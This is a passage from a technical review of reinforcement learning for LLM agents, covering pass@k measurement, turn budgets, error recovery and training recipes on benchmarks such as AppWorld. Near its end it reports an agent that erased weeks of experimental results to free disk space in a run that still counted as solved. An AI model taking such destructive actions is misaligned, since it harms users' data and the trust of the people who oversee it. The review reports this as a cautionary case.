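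The base model also solved 67 of these questions with a single search, so most of them did not require a chain. Min, Wallace and colleagues had already found this weakness in HotpotQA in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019). They examined 100 chained questions, each with its ten paragraphs, and judged that only 27 needed information from both relevant paragraphs. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve was created to protect. Only one of its ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can find the answer without knowing which animal the reserve protects.

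Min and colleagues' readers could see all the paragraphs, whereas the search agent saw one at a time, so the share of questions that required two searches may have been higher for the agent. But with only ten paragraphs to search, lucky finds are likely. An agent that retrieved one paragraph at random per attempt would have a 99.9% chance of finding any particular one at least once in 64 attempts. It would still have to recognize the answer, but repeated attempts can partly replace a second search here, which they could not do if the agent had to search the whole web.

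Raising the search limit from two to five also lowered the base model's accuracy with one attempt on comparison questions, from 31.6% to 18.6%. Zhai and colleagues' theory doesn't allow for this drop. They prove that pass@(k,T) can never fall as T grows, because an agent can leave its extra searches unused. But the proof assumes that an agent behaves the same way under every limit until it runs out of searches. The looser limit may instead have encouraged the base model to keep searching when it should have answered.

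This changes how to interpret RL's nine-point lead on comparison questions at one attempt. With two searches allowed, the RL agent scored 29.9%, slightly below the base model. With five, it scored 27.8%, a much smaller drop than the base model's. RL seems to have helped mainly by stopping the agent from wasting searches when the limit was generous.

### What changed inside the attempts

Zhai and colleagues used three tests to find out how RL had changed the agent's behaviour on chained questions.

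They first measured the base model's perplexity on the RL agent's successful attempts, to see which parts the base model was less likely to generate. Across 200 such attempts, perplexity averaged 2.07 for the text of the searches and 3.08 for the reasoning and answers. They concluded that RL had mainly changed how the agent used the paragraphs it found, and had changed its searches less.

The gap may only reflect the difference between the two kinds of text. A search often repeats names from the question, so its words are easier to predict than those of free reasoning. The SFT agent was trained quite differently, but its attempts had nearly the same ratio, with a perplexity of 2.73 for searches and 3.93 for reasoning. The RL agent's lower figures do show that it stayed closer to the base model than the SFT agent did.

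The next test counted the different sequences of searches each agent produced in 64 attempts at a question. The base model averaged 40.1, the RL agent 45.5 and the SFT agent only 14.7. RL had not made the agent's searches less varied, whereas SFT had largely replaced the base model's searches with a small set of others. Of the RL agent's sequences, 83.9% never appeared in the base model's attempts at the same question. This doesn't show that they were new strategies, because changing one word was enough to make a sequence count as different. A second set of attempts by the base model would also have contained many sequences that weren't in its first, but Zhai and colleagues don't report how many.

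Greater variety could itself explain the results on chained questions. The Codex experiments showed that more varied sampling can lower accuracy at one attempt but raise the chance of at least one success in many. The RL agent's scores changed in this way, so sampling the base model at a higher temperature might have produced a similar curve without RL. Zhai and colleagues tested only one temperature, 0.7, and list a wider test among their most important next steps.

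Finally, they tried to separate the search plan from the reasoning. They took the first successful attempt at each chained question, removed the agent's reasoning, and gave the searches and retrieved paragraphs to either the base model or the RL agent to answer.

| Searches taken from | Answer written by | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 10 of 77 |
| Base model | RL agent | 11 of 77 |
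| RL agent | Base model | 12 of 81 |
| RL agent | RL agent | 12 of 81 |

These differences are too small to show anything. The low scores are a bigger problem, because every set of searches came from an attempt that had ended in the right answer. Zhai and colleagues attribute the drop to the new prompt, which removed the usual cue to reason before answering. The test may therefore have removed the skill it was meant to measure. Zhai and colleagues also see a slight tilt towards better search plans in these results, which fits poorly with their conclusion from the perplexity test.

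The most direct evidence is in the attempts at the five newly solved questions. On all five, the base model's first search found the linking person or thing, but its next step went wrong. It rephrased the original question, made the second search too specific, or picked the wrong name. The RL agent usually began with nearly the same search, then copied the right name into the next one. This looks like a real improvement in connecting two steps, but the five questions were chosen because the RL agent had solved them, so they can't show how common the improvement was.

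Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded the agent's abilities through reweighting. They say the base model already produced useful strategies occasionally, and RL made them more common. Their conclusion is consistent if "expansion" means solving new questions within 64 attempts. It conflicts with their formal definition, which allows unlimited attempts, because a base model that occasionally used the right strategy would eventually have solved the question.

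### RL and imitation on the same questions

The difference between RL and SFT on chained questions is clearer. The RL agent solved nine questions that the SFT agent did not, and the SFT agent solved one that the RL agent did not. By the same exact test, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance with probability

$$2 \times \frac{1 + 10}{2^{10}} \approx 0.02.$$

The study included nine such comparisons, between three pairs of agents on three types of problem, so one result at this level is suggestive and not conclusive. The SFT agent lost seven questions relative to the base model and gained three, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.34). Over all 300 problems, it solved more than the base model, 247 compared with 243, while the RL agent solved 251.

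Zhai and colleagues attribute the nine-to-one split to the way each agent learned, because both trained on the same questions, but the two agents trained on different amounts of material. The RL agent learned from 16,000 of its own attempts over 1,000 steps, which took about 55 hours on one GPU. The SFT agent went through 200 demonstrations three times, in about 12 minutes. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) criticizes earlier comparisons for the same kind of mismatch. In its reasoning experiments, SFT generalized at least as well as RL when it used as many samples and a suitable mixture of sources.

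The demonstrations were also unusually rigid. Every search in them used the exact title of a relevant paragraph, so the agent had little chance to learn what to do after a bad search. With one search, it scored 54, far below the base model's 67, which suggests that it had learned a two-search routine and did badly when it couldn't finish the routine.

Richer demonstrations can have the opposite effect. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) found that imitating worked-out reasoning increased the variety of a model's correct solutions, while RL mainly reduced the variety of its wrong ones. In Ji and colleagues' search experiments, training on 4,000 full demonstrations from a stronger agent helped much more than ordinary RL. Zhai and colleagues recommend RL over imitation for tasks like these, but their experiment supports this only when the alternative is imitating a few hundred templated examples.

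The RL run was small too, which may explain why it didn't improve accuracy with one attempt on chained questions, even though its reward encouraged exactly that. *Search-R1* (2025) trained agents of the same size on two full question collections, including HotpotQA, which has about 90,000 training questions. Starting from the instruction-tuned model, RL reached 37.0% on HotpotQA with one attempt, while the same kind of model scored 18.7% with Search-o1, a method that adds searching without further training. These agents searched all of Wikipedia, so their scores aren't directly comparable with Zhai and colagues', but RL for search clearly doesn't always lower accuracy with one attempt. *Search-R1* did not test whether the base model would catch up if given many attempts.

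### From two searches to many

A task with dozens of dependent steps would offer far fewer of the shortcuts that helped the base model here. An agent repairing a large program can't easily guess the contents of a file it hasn't opened, and it may see an error message only after making a change. Repeated short attempts would then be a poor substitute for one long one, as in the ideal version of the Radiohead question. Zhai and colleagues' argument for measuring turns as well as attempts is therefore stronger for long tasks than for their own test, where two searches were nearly always enough.

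The habit they saw on the five new questions would also matter more on a long task, because a modest improvement at each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing, as in the earlier ten-step example. We can't tell from this experiment whether RL would produce such an improvement, because the experiment used one 7-billion-parameter model, one search tool and ten paragraphs per question, and never allowed more than five searches. A lead that appears only after many attempts also wouldn't help much on a long task that someone can run only once.

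A stricter test could use questions from *MuSiQue* (2021), which were made by linking simpler questions and selected because they required connected reasoning. It would also need a much larger collection to search, several training runs and more attempts by the base model. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) later applied pass@(k,T) to other environments and found that RL's lead there depended on allowing enough turns.

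## Many-turn environments: better recovery, not better single steps

Zhai and colleagues' search agent rarely needed more than two searches, so their experiment couldn't show how RL affects an agent that must act and read the result dozens of times. Zhu and colleagues applied pass@(k,T) to environments that allow up to 70 turns per attempt. Their RL-trained agents outperformed the base models at every number of attempts measured. In the same situation, however, the trained agents usually chose no better action than the base models, except after a mistake.

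### Five environments and up to 128 attempts

The environments differ in what the agent does on each turn and how many turns it has:

- FrozenLake (70 turns): the agent moves across a grid of ice towards a goal, avoiding holes.
- DeepCoder-MT (10 turns): it submits a program, sees the unit-test results and revises the program.
- BFCL-v3 (24 turns): it calls software functions to carry out a user's requests.
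- InterCode-SQL (10 turns): it queries a database to answer a question.
- Terminal-Bench 1.0 (50 turns): it completes tasks by typing commands in a terminal.

The base models were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba had already trained to reason and follow instructions. Zhu and colleagues trained them with GRPO, using 16 attempts per task and a reward for the final outcome. They repeated the comparison with PPO and with GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that assigns credit to individual steps by also comparing attempts that pass through the same state. They also trained two models from other families, one on FrozenLake and one on DeepCoder-MT.

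In all these comparisons, the RL-trained model's pass@k stayed above its base model's as k rose, up to k = 128 in the main curves. In mathematics, by contrast, Yue and colleagues had seen base models catch up within tens or hundreds of attempts. Zhu and colleagues conclude that RL can push an agent past its base model's empirical capability boundary.

The curves alone can't show whether the agents learned new strategies, because ideal reweighting would also keep the trained model ahead at every k. They also average over tasks, so the trained model could have lost the ability to solve some tasks without this being visible in the curves.

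*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. It compares four sizes of Google's Gemma-4, from 4 to 31 billion parameters, before and after post-training. The pretrained models, run inside a harness (a program that helps them act as agents), caught up with the post-trained ones on agentic tasks when they had enough attempts, and larger models needed fewer attempts. The two results don't strictly conflict, since Zhu and colleagues started from post-trained models and measured only what further RL added. But they tested no language model above 8 billion parameters, and the Gemma results suggest that a lead from RL at that size might not last in larger models.

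### When turns run short

Zhu and colleagues then fixed the number of attempts at eight and reduced the number of turns. The table shows the share of tasks that Qwen3-8B solved at least once, first for the base model and then for the GRPO-trained model.

| Environment | 25% of turns | 50% | 75% | All turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 34.0 / 31.9 | 49.5 / 58.8 | 52.7 / 68.5 | 58.5 / 78.0 |
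| DeepCoder-MT | 42.8 / 31.5 | 51.6 / 54.5 | 54.6 / 60.8 | 56.8 / 66.5 |
| BFCL-v3 | 4.8 / 3.8 | 23.2 / 27.5 | 29.4 / 39.0 | 37.8 / 45.0 |
| InterCode-SQL | 29.8 / 27.0 | 34.9 / 40.5 | 37.6 / 45.7 | 40.8 / 49.4 |

The trained model led by 7 to 20 points with all its turns but trailed in every environment with only a quarter of them. On DeepCoder-MT, it trailed by 11 points.

A low turn limit makes some tasks impossible. If the shortest path across a FrozenLake map takes 25 moves, no agent can finish it in 17. Zhu and colleagues therefore calculated how many tasks a perfect agent could solve at each limit, and both models fell far below that maximum. On DeepCoder-MT the maximum is always 100%, because each turn submits a whole program and a perfect programmer would need only one. After RL, the model was worse at getting a program right within the first few submissions.

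### The same state, two models

To compare single actions, Zhu and colleagues collected equal numbers of intermediate states from attempts by the base Qwen3-4B and by its GRPO-trained version. At each state, they sampled 16 next actions from each model, then averaged the quality of each set.

On FrozenLake, an action's exact value could be calculated by assuming perfect play afterwards. The value shrinks by 5% for each further step to the goal. If reaching the goal is worth 1, a move that leaves ten steps to go is worth about 0.60, and one that leaves twelve is worth 0.54. On DeepCoder-MT, an action's quality was the share of unit tests that the submitted program passed.

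The trained model did better than the base model in only 42.8% of the FrozenLake states and 46.8% of the DeepCoder-MT states, and its average quality was slightly lower. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single actions fell by 0.097.

With ten turns available, submitting a rough program to see which tests fail may be a good move, even though the program scores poorly on this measure. This explanation fits FrozenLake less well, because the calculated values there already account for the rest of the game.

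Another possible explanation is how GRPO assigns credit. An attempt that crosses the lake in 15 moves and one that wanders for 60 earn the same reward, so training reinforces the wandering along with the recovery. Consistent with this, the two algorithms with finer-grained credit did better on FrozenLake. With a quarter of the turns, Qwen3-4B scored 38.4% after GiGPO and 38.5% after PPO, compared with 30.3% before training and 28.7% after GRPO. On DeepCoder-MT, where attempts rarely pass through the same state, neither GiGPO nor PPO prevented the loss.

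### After a mistake

The result changed when Zhu and colleagues put both models in a state that followed an error. On FrozenLake, they made a random move that took the agent further from the goal. On DeepCoder-MT, they had a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, change the program so it passed fewer tests. They describe both methods as proxies for real errors.

| | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| RL-trained model acts better, ordinary states | 42.8% | 46.8% |
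| RL-trained model acts better, after an injected error | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Task success after an injected error, base model | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Task success after an injected error, RL-trained model | 51.3% | 38.5% |

The first two rows are the best evidence that RL improved recovery in particular, because on the same measure the base model scores better in ordinary states and the trained model scores better after errors. The trained model's leads of 13 and 16 points in success rate may instead reflect a general advantage, because it also succeeds more often when it starts a task from the beginning, and Zhu and colleagues don't give matching success rates from ordinary intermediate states.

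They also found that the trained model's actions compared better with the base model's late in an attempt than early on. This may be the same effect, because an agent still revising its program on the eighth turn has already failed seven times, so late states mostly follow errors.

Injected errors could be easier to fix than an agent's own, since whatever caused an agent's mistake may still affect its next action. Zhu and colleagues tested recovery from real errors on BFCL. They took 191 partial attempts that contained a faulty function call, about half from the trained model and half from the base model, and had both models take the next action. The trained model corrected 41.4% of the faults and the base model 27.2%. In one case, the trained model removed an argument that the function didn't accept instead of repeating the faulty call.

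Li and Cai (2026), in *ReflectPO*, found almost the reverse. RL reduced the number of errors their model made but left the share it recovered from largely unchanged. They trained Qwen3-8B with Reinforce++, an ordinary RL algorithm, and had GPT-5.6 Terra mark the errors in Qwen3-8B's attempts on BFCL-v3 and τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks. Before training, the model recovered from only 18.7% of its wrong steps.

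The studies may conflict partly because they counted different errors. If training eliminates the easy errors, those that remain are harder to fix, and an agent that has improved at recovery can still show the same recovery rate. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both models the same errors. Li and Cai's RL run also raised the model's overall score by only 1.7 points, so it may have changed the model too little to affect recovery. Still, their result casts doubt on whether an outcome reward reliably teaches an agent to recover.

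Training aimed at recovery has had modest success. Li and Cai restarted failed attempts partway through with a hint from a stronger model, and rewarded the agent for improving on its first attempt. This raised the step recovery rate 2.5 points above that of ordinary RL. In *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had the model retry its own failed function calls with diagnostic feedback, and reported a 5.7-point gain in recovery.

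### Ordinary actions, unlikely trajectories

To find out how an agent can solve more tasks without choosing better actions in most situations, Zhu and colleagues examined the probabilities that each model assigns to recorded Terminal-Bench attempts.

They first measured how surprising single actions are to the base model, using the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to an action's text. The average was 12.20 for the trained model's actions and 10.25 for the base model's own, and the two ranges overlapped heavily. For whole trajectories they added up a log-likelihood ratio over the turns:

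$$\text{LLR} = \sum_{t} \big[\log \pi_{\text{RL}}(r_t \mid h_t) - \log \pi_{\text{B}}(r_t \mid h_t)\big],$$

where $r_t$ is everything the model wrote on turn t, including its reasoning, and $h_t$ is everything that came before. A positive total means that the trajectory is more likely under the RL-trained model than under the base model.

The total reached about 228 for successful trajectories by the trained model and about 26 for those by the base model. These are natural logarithms, so 228 means that the trained model was about 10⁹⁹ times as likely as the base model to write that exact text. Length doesn't explain the gap, because a difference of 185.9 remained when Zhu and colleagues paired trajectories of similar length on the same task. On BFCL, the difference was 805.8. They suggest that each action is plausible under the base model but that the model would almost never produce the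 whole sequence, which could explain how RL takes an agent past the base model's boundary.

The numbers measure the probability of exact texts rather than strategies, so they are weaker evidence of expansion than they appear to be. Suppose a model can write either "Let me check" or "I will check" at one point in every turn. The base model picks the first phrase 10% of the time and the trained model picks it 90% of the time. Over 50 turns, this change in wording alone adds about 88 to the average ratio for the trained model's trajectories, even though no command has changed. Three such changes would account for more than 228. Any model whose wording has drifted will get a positive ratio, on average, on its own text.

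The two measurements also differ in that the surprise score counts only action tokens, while the trajectory ratio includes the reasoning. Much of the 228 could therefore come from changes in the agent's written reasoning.

The figure of 26 for the base model's own trajectories also calls for caution. A model should rarely produce text to which another model assigns a much higher probability. If both sets of probabilities were the ones the models sample from, the chance of a figure as high as 26 would be below one in 100 billion. Zhu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens, and a possible cause is that they computed the probabilities at the standard temperature of 1. A trained model that had simply become more confident would then score well on almost any typical text, including the base model's.

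A better test would group trajectories by the agent's actions, such as which files it opens and in what order, and compare how often each model produces each group. Zhai and colleagues took a step in that direction by counting sequences of searches.

### A hundred steps

The ratio can't establish a new strategy, but it is true that small changes multiply, as in the earlier ten-step example, and over 100 steps an even smaller change is enough. Suppose all 100 steps must go right, and RL raises the success rate of each from 90% to 98%.

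| Success per step | Success per attempt | At least one success in 64 attempts | Attempts for an even chance of one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 0.2% | about 26,000 |
| 98% | 13% | 99.99% | 5 |

Each step is only 1.09 times as likely to succeed as before, but the whole task is 5,000 times as likely. Reweighting each step would therefore look like expansion in an experiment with 64 attempts. The base model could complete the task, but it would probably fail even in 10,000 attempts.

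RL on the 100-step task itself would be unlikely to produce this improvement. At a success rate of 0.003%, only about one in 2,350 groups of 16 attempts would contain a success. A 20-step task made of the same kinds of step would be a much better place to start, because the base model would finish it 12% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, express the same relationship as a length. If each step succeeds with probability p, the longest task that a model completes with probability s has about

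$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. For a success rate of one half, raising p from 90% to 98% extends that length from about 7 steps to about 34.

### What errors do to the calculation

Sinha and colleagues state that this formula assumes every step has the same chance of success, steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task. Real agents violate all three assumptions, and the violations shift the result in different directions.

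Agents' errors tend to come one after another. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent attempts in programming, computer use and science. In the attempts with a label for every step, a wrong step made the next one 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of attempts.

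Sinha and colleagues showed that a model's own errors can cause more errors. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. When the researchers replaced earlier answers with wrong ones, later answers became less accurate, even in very large models. Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which RL had trained to reason before answering, were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong. RL may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern of errors. But these models also don't see their earlier reasoning, and removing earlier turns from the conversation helped the other models too, so RL may not be the reason.

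Dependence between steps can also make long tasks easier than the formula predicts. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), agents work through chains of requests to simulated web services. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of single subtasks. If the subtasks were independent, it would complete about 35% of 20-subtask chains, but it completed 72.7%. One reason is that a model that can handle the early parts of a chain can usually handle the later ones. Another is that the grader doesn't check every intermediate result.

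Recovery matters most for interpreting Zhu and colleagues' results, because an agent that can recover can make an error without failing the task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a model in which an attempt is on track, off track or failed. Suppose an agent on track has a 3% chance of going off track at each step. Once off track, it has a 5% chance per step of failing for good and some chance of getting back on track. The table shows how many attempts avoid failure at two recovery rates.

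| Steps | 10% recovery per step | 50% recovery per step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44% | 77% |
| 500 | 1.3% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 0.016% | 7.5% |

Both agents make new errors equally often while on track. They differ only in what they do after an error, the pattern Zhu and colleagues reported. At 100 steps the advantage is moderate, and the weaker agent could make up for it with two more attempts. At 1,000 steps it would need more than 4,000 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one run without failure. Better recovery can therefore look like a new ability, just as better single steps can.

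Evidence from real attempts is consistent with this picture but doesn't prove it. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that made errors completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from all of them and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Recovering from only some errors was no better than recovering from none, with 18.0% of tasks completed. Easier tasks probably make both recovery and completion more likely, so recovery probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

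### Practising with fewer turns

The trained agents may do poorly under tight turn limits because of how Zhu and colleagues trained them. The prompt states how many turns the agent has, but in ordinary training that number was always the maximum. The agent never had to finish quickly, so it had no reason to learn to act differently when given fewer turns.

Their alternative, BudgetMix RL, changes only the turn limit. For each task, it picks a limit at random from ten values, ranging from a tenth of the usual number of turns to the full number. An agent that runs out of turns gets no reward. With a high limit, the agent can still earn the reward by correcting its mistakes, but with a low one it has to act well from the start.

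With GRPO and a quarter of the turns, this raised Qwen3-8B's score from 31.9% to 40.8% on FrozenLake and from 31.5% to 45.5% on DeepCoder-MT, so the trained model now beat its base model on both. Across both model sizes, three algorithms and four environments, BudgetMix beat ordinary RL by an average of 7.5 points with a quarter of the turns, 5.3 with half and 4.0 with three-quarters. With all the turns, the two methods scored about the same.

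BudgetMix also stopped the decline in single-step quality during training, and in the test on matched states, the model trained with it chose better actions than the base model. The lack of single-step improvement therefore came at least partly from rewarding slow and fast successes equally, and is not a general property of agentic RL.

Training an agent with random limits doesn't guarantee that it will respect them. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) warns that when training enforces limits only on average, an agent can exceed tight limits and compensate by staying well under generous ones. It proposes a separate constraint for each limit. Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem in their tests by cutting the agent off at the limit, but a deployed agent may have a budget of money or time that nothing enforces.

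### Where recovery pays off

If RL mainly improves recovery, its benefits on long tasks will depend on whether the environment reveals mistakes and lets the agent undo them. Software repair does both, since a failed test reveals an error and the agent can edit the file again. Rahman and colleagues found that programming agents often overlooked their errors but recovered because of such feedback, whereas agents operating a computer noticed their errors but stayed stuck. RL may therefore help agents complete longer tasks more in programming than in settings where a wrong action produces no visible sign.

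Being good at recovery doesn't help an agent that has already sent a payment or deleted the only copy of a file. Rahman and colleagues describe a run that counted as solved even though the agent had erased weeks of experimental results to free disk space. An outcome reward would have reinforced that deletion along with the rest of the attempt. For tasks where mistakes like these are possible, a developer would need to reward careful single steps as well as the final result, and to test the agent with few turns and no second attempt.

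It is also harder to tell from success counts whether RL taught an agent new strategies when the tasks are long. As tasks get longer, a smaller improvement can turn a practically impossible task into a routine one, and it becomes less feasible to resample the base model enough times to check whether it could have done the task. A research agent that begins to finish week-long projects after RL may have learned a new way of working, or it may only have become quicker to notice a failed experiment and run it again.

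## Everyday apps and software repair: is the ceiling in RL or in the recipe?

Zhu and colleagues' trained agents outperformed their base models at every number of attempts measured. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) instead reports a ceiling in its four environments, where no standard RL method produced an agent that solved more tasks in one attempt than its base model solved in many.

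Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, reply that this ceiling comes from how researchers run the training, not from RL itself. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to complete 87% of the tasks in a test of everyday apps, up from an average of 32% for its base model. However, they gave the base model only four attempts at each task, so they did not measure the ceiling they say they broke.

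### One trained attempt against 2,048 untrained ones

Szot and colleagues, who work at Apple, trained separate agents for each environment:

- Coding: the agent writes a Python program for a hard programming problem, sees any errors or failed tests, and gets one chance to revise it. There were 606 training problems.
- AppWorld: the agent writes code that operates a set of simulated apps. Szot and colleagues used only the easy tasks, 36 of them for training, and allowed 16 steps per attempt.
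- AndroidWorld: the agent operates a phone from screenshots by tapping, swiping and typing.
- Language Rearrangement: a simulated household robot moves objects around a home as instructed.

The base models were small Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, already tuned to follow instructions. To find each model's ceiling, the researchers kept doubling the number of attempts until it solved no additional training tasks.

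In coding, the base model solved 69% of the training problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. After GRPO, the agent solved 64% in a single attempt. Methods designed to make GRPO explore more, such as rewarding uncertain token choices, did not pass 69% either. Szot and colleagues took this to confirm that what Yue and colleagues had found in mathematics also holds for agents.

Like Yue and colleagues' sampling efficiency gap, a comparison of one attempt with 2,048 tests how well GRPO reweights, not whether it expands what the model can solve. Testing for expansion requires giving both models many attempts. Szot and colleagues also plotted the results of doing this, and the GRPO agent's curve rose to about the base model's maximum. This suggests that GRPO didn't much expand or shrink the set of these problems that the base model could solve.

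That result is less surprising given how many attempts the agent made during training. It made about 1,700 at each problem per thousand updates, so GRPO searched for solutions about as widely as the resampling test did.

Szot and colleagues' method, strategy-guided exploration (SGE), did pass the ceiling. Before each action, the agent writes a short strategy, sampled at a high temperature so that strategies vary. It then chooses the action at a lower temperature. In some attempts it also reads a strategy that failed on the same task earlier in training, criticizes it and writes a better one. The coding agent trained this way solved 73% of the problems with one attempt, about 24 more than its base model had solved in 2,048 attempts. The household robot also passed its base model's ceiling with one attempt. The AppWorld and AndroidWorld agents passed theirs only when they, too, got several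 attempts.

One phone task shows why writing a strategy helps. To change a file's extension from .md to .txt, the agent had to open a dropdown menu. In sixteen ordinary samples, it tapped slightly different points in the same wrong place. When it wrote a strategy first, its taps spread over the whole dialogue box, and one of them hit the menu.

The base model in that example could already produce the right tap when sampled differently. Mixing the two temperatures also raised the untrained coding model's pass@16. The 69% ceiling therefore applies to the base model under one way of sampling, and the model may have been able to solve some of the 24 extra problems under another. Still, the same base model with the same reward ended at 64% or 73% depending on how it explored during training, so at least part of the ceiling came from the recipe.

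### Why trainers leave out the hardest tasks

The full AppWorld benchmark has nine apps, 457 functions for operating them and 735 tasks, such as sending money to friends through a payments app. The agent writes Python, reads the output and continues, often for dozens of turns. Tests then check whether the apps ended in the right state. Only 90 of the tasks are for training, and they come in three levels of difficulty.

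*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025) introduced LOOP, an early RL method for AppWorld. It trained Qwen2.5-32B with six attempts per task and rewarded the fraction of tests passed. The LOOP team left out the hardest level because those tasks did not help and even made the agent worse. But the untrained model, when resampled heavily, solved 87 of the 90 training tasks, so it could solve all but at most three of the tasks they dropped, though perhaps very rarely.

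Developers of software agents make similar choices. *SWE-Universe* (2026) removed tasks that were too hard or too easy for the base model before starting RL. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports training on code repairs scored by another language model. It ignored every problem on which none of 16 attempts scored above 0.5, because such problems made training less stable and less effective.

Pu and colleagues think that hard tasks look harmful because trainers make too few attempts at them. With a strict reward, only a group that mixes successes and failures is useful to GRPO. For n independent attempts with success rate p, the chance of such a group is

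$$P_{\text{sig}} = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

Pu and colleagues call this the task's signal coverage. For a task with a 5% success rate, it is 27% with LOOP's six attempts, 34% with eight and 81% with 32. When p is small, a trainer who wants a useful group with probability τ needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1-\tau)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

attempts. For 80% coverage, that means 32 attempts at a success rate of 5%, about 160 at 1%, and about 1,600 at 0.1%.

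Small groups also make the signal erratic. When one attempt in a group of n succeeds, GRPO gives it an advantage of $\sqrt{n-1}$ and each failure $-1/\sqrt{n-1}$. In a group of eight, the lone success counts seven times as much as any one failure, and GRPO also reinforces whatever else the agent did in that attempt. At a 5% success rate, 83% of useful groups of eight contain just one success, compared with 40% of useful groups of 32.

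This explanation doesn't fit LOOP very well, because LOOP gave partial credit. A group of failed attempts could still have unequal rewards, so the hard tasks did provide a training signal, though perhaps a misleading one. Partial credit can reinforce near misses, as it did in Manufactoria. The code-repair run in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* also used graded scores. Suppose half of a group of failed repairs score 0.10 and the other half 0.12. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns this tiny difference into advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if half the repairs had succeeded. Noise in the grading could then affect the model's training as much as real success. A strict reward would fix this problem, but larger groups would not.

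### Larger groups and fewer updates

Pu and colleagues applied their recipe, CANOPY, to Qwen3-14B, which Alibaba had already trained to reason and follow instructions. At each training step, the agent attempted each of the 90 AppWorld tasks 32 times, including the hardest, with up to 50 turns per attempt. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. Training lasted 90 steps and used no demonstrations.

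Practising the same 90 tasks so often can narrow an agent's behaviour, which Pu and colleagues call policy drift. To guard against it, they updated the model only once per step, using all 2,880 attempts together, so that it never learned from attempts made by an older version of itself (on-policy training). They also used a small KL penalty to keep the model close to the original base model throughout, whereas ProRL repeatedly reset its reference model.

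They also averaged the loss over all the tokens the agent wrote, instead of averaging within each attempt first. Averaging within attempts makes a token in a 20,000-token attempt count only a tenth as much as one in a 2,000-token attempt, which weakens the signal from long attempts where the agent recovers from errors.

The table shows the percentage of test tasks each agent solved. Each agent attempted every task four times, and "best of four" counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The normal set has 168 tasks. The challenge set has 417, including some with apps that never appeared in training.

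| Agent | Normal, average | Normal, best of four | Challenge, average | Challenge, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 100 turns | 32.4 | 58.9 | 19.7 | 37.7 |
| Trained, 50 turns | 79.5 | 89.2 | 54.6 | 67.7 |
| Trained, 100 turns | 83.2 | 93.5 | 66.1 | 82.5 |

Pu and colleagues submitted a single run to the public leaderboard in February 2026. It scored 86.9 on the normal set and 67.6 on the challenge set, then the top result. LOOP had reached 72.6 and 47.2 with a model more than twice as large.

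The contrast with Szot and colleagues is even sharper. On easy AppWorld tasks the agent had not trained on, their GRPO run raised the success rate from 47.8% to 49.3%, with a standard error of 5 points. SGE, starting from the same Qwen3-8B, reached 66.6%. Their GRPO run used a smaller model than CANOPY, eight attempts per group, fewer training tasks and fewer turns, so we can't tell which difference mattered. But the comparison does show that a failed run is weak evidence of how much RL can improve an agent on a benchmark.

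### Which parts of the recipe mattered

Pu and colleagues retrained the model six times, changing one part of the recipe each time. The scores are averages of four runs on the normal test set with 50 turns.

| Recipe | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 79.5 | – |
| Partial credit instead of the strict reward | 77.7 | −1.8 |
| Loss averaged within each attempt first | 74.1 | −5.4 |
| Hardest tasks left out | 73.5 | −6.0 |
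| No KL penalty | 72.5 | −7.0 |
| 8 attempts per task instead of 32 | 63.1 | −16.4 |
| Two updates per batch instead of one | 62.1 | −17.4 |

Each row comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may not be reliable. Pu and colleagues treat the 1.8-point loss from partial credit as only suggestive. The loss is consistent with the experiments on ordinary programming tasks, where partial credit brought little lasting benefit once the model already succeeded sometimes.

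The drop with eight attempts per task is weaker support for the coverage formula than it appears, because that run also made only a quarter as many attempts in total. If the model doesn't change in between, four groups of eight are exactly as likely to contain at least one success as one group of 32, so a large group finds no more successes per attempt. It may use them better, because each update is based on more evidence, but BroRL's advantage from large groups was only a third of a point when both runs used equal compute. Pu and colleagues say the most important missing check is a run with the same total number of attempts.

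The drop in performance from making two updates per batch is also hard to explain. That run made twice as many updates, each from half as many attempts. The second update in each pair used slightly outdated attempts, but the model had barely changed since making them. Pu and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to the whole change and not to outdated data alone. They did observe that the variety of the agent's output collapsed, as it did without the KL penalty.

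The result for the hardest tasks is the opposite of LOOP's. As training progressed, the agent began to solve the easier tasks on every attempt, so it no longer learned from them. The hardest tasks kept producing a mix of successes and failures the longest, so leaving them out removed much of the remaining training signal.

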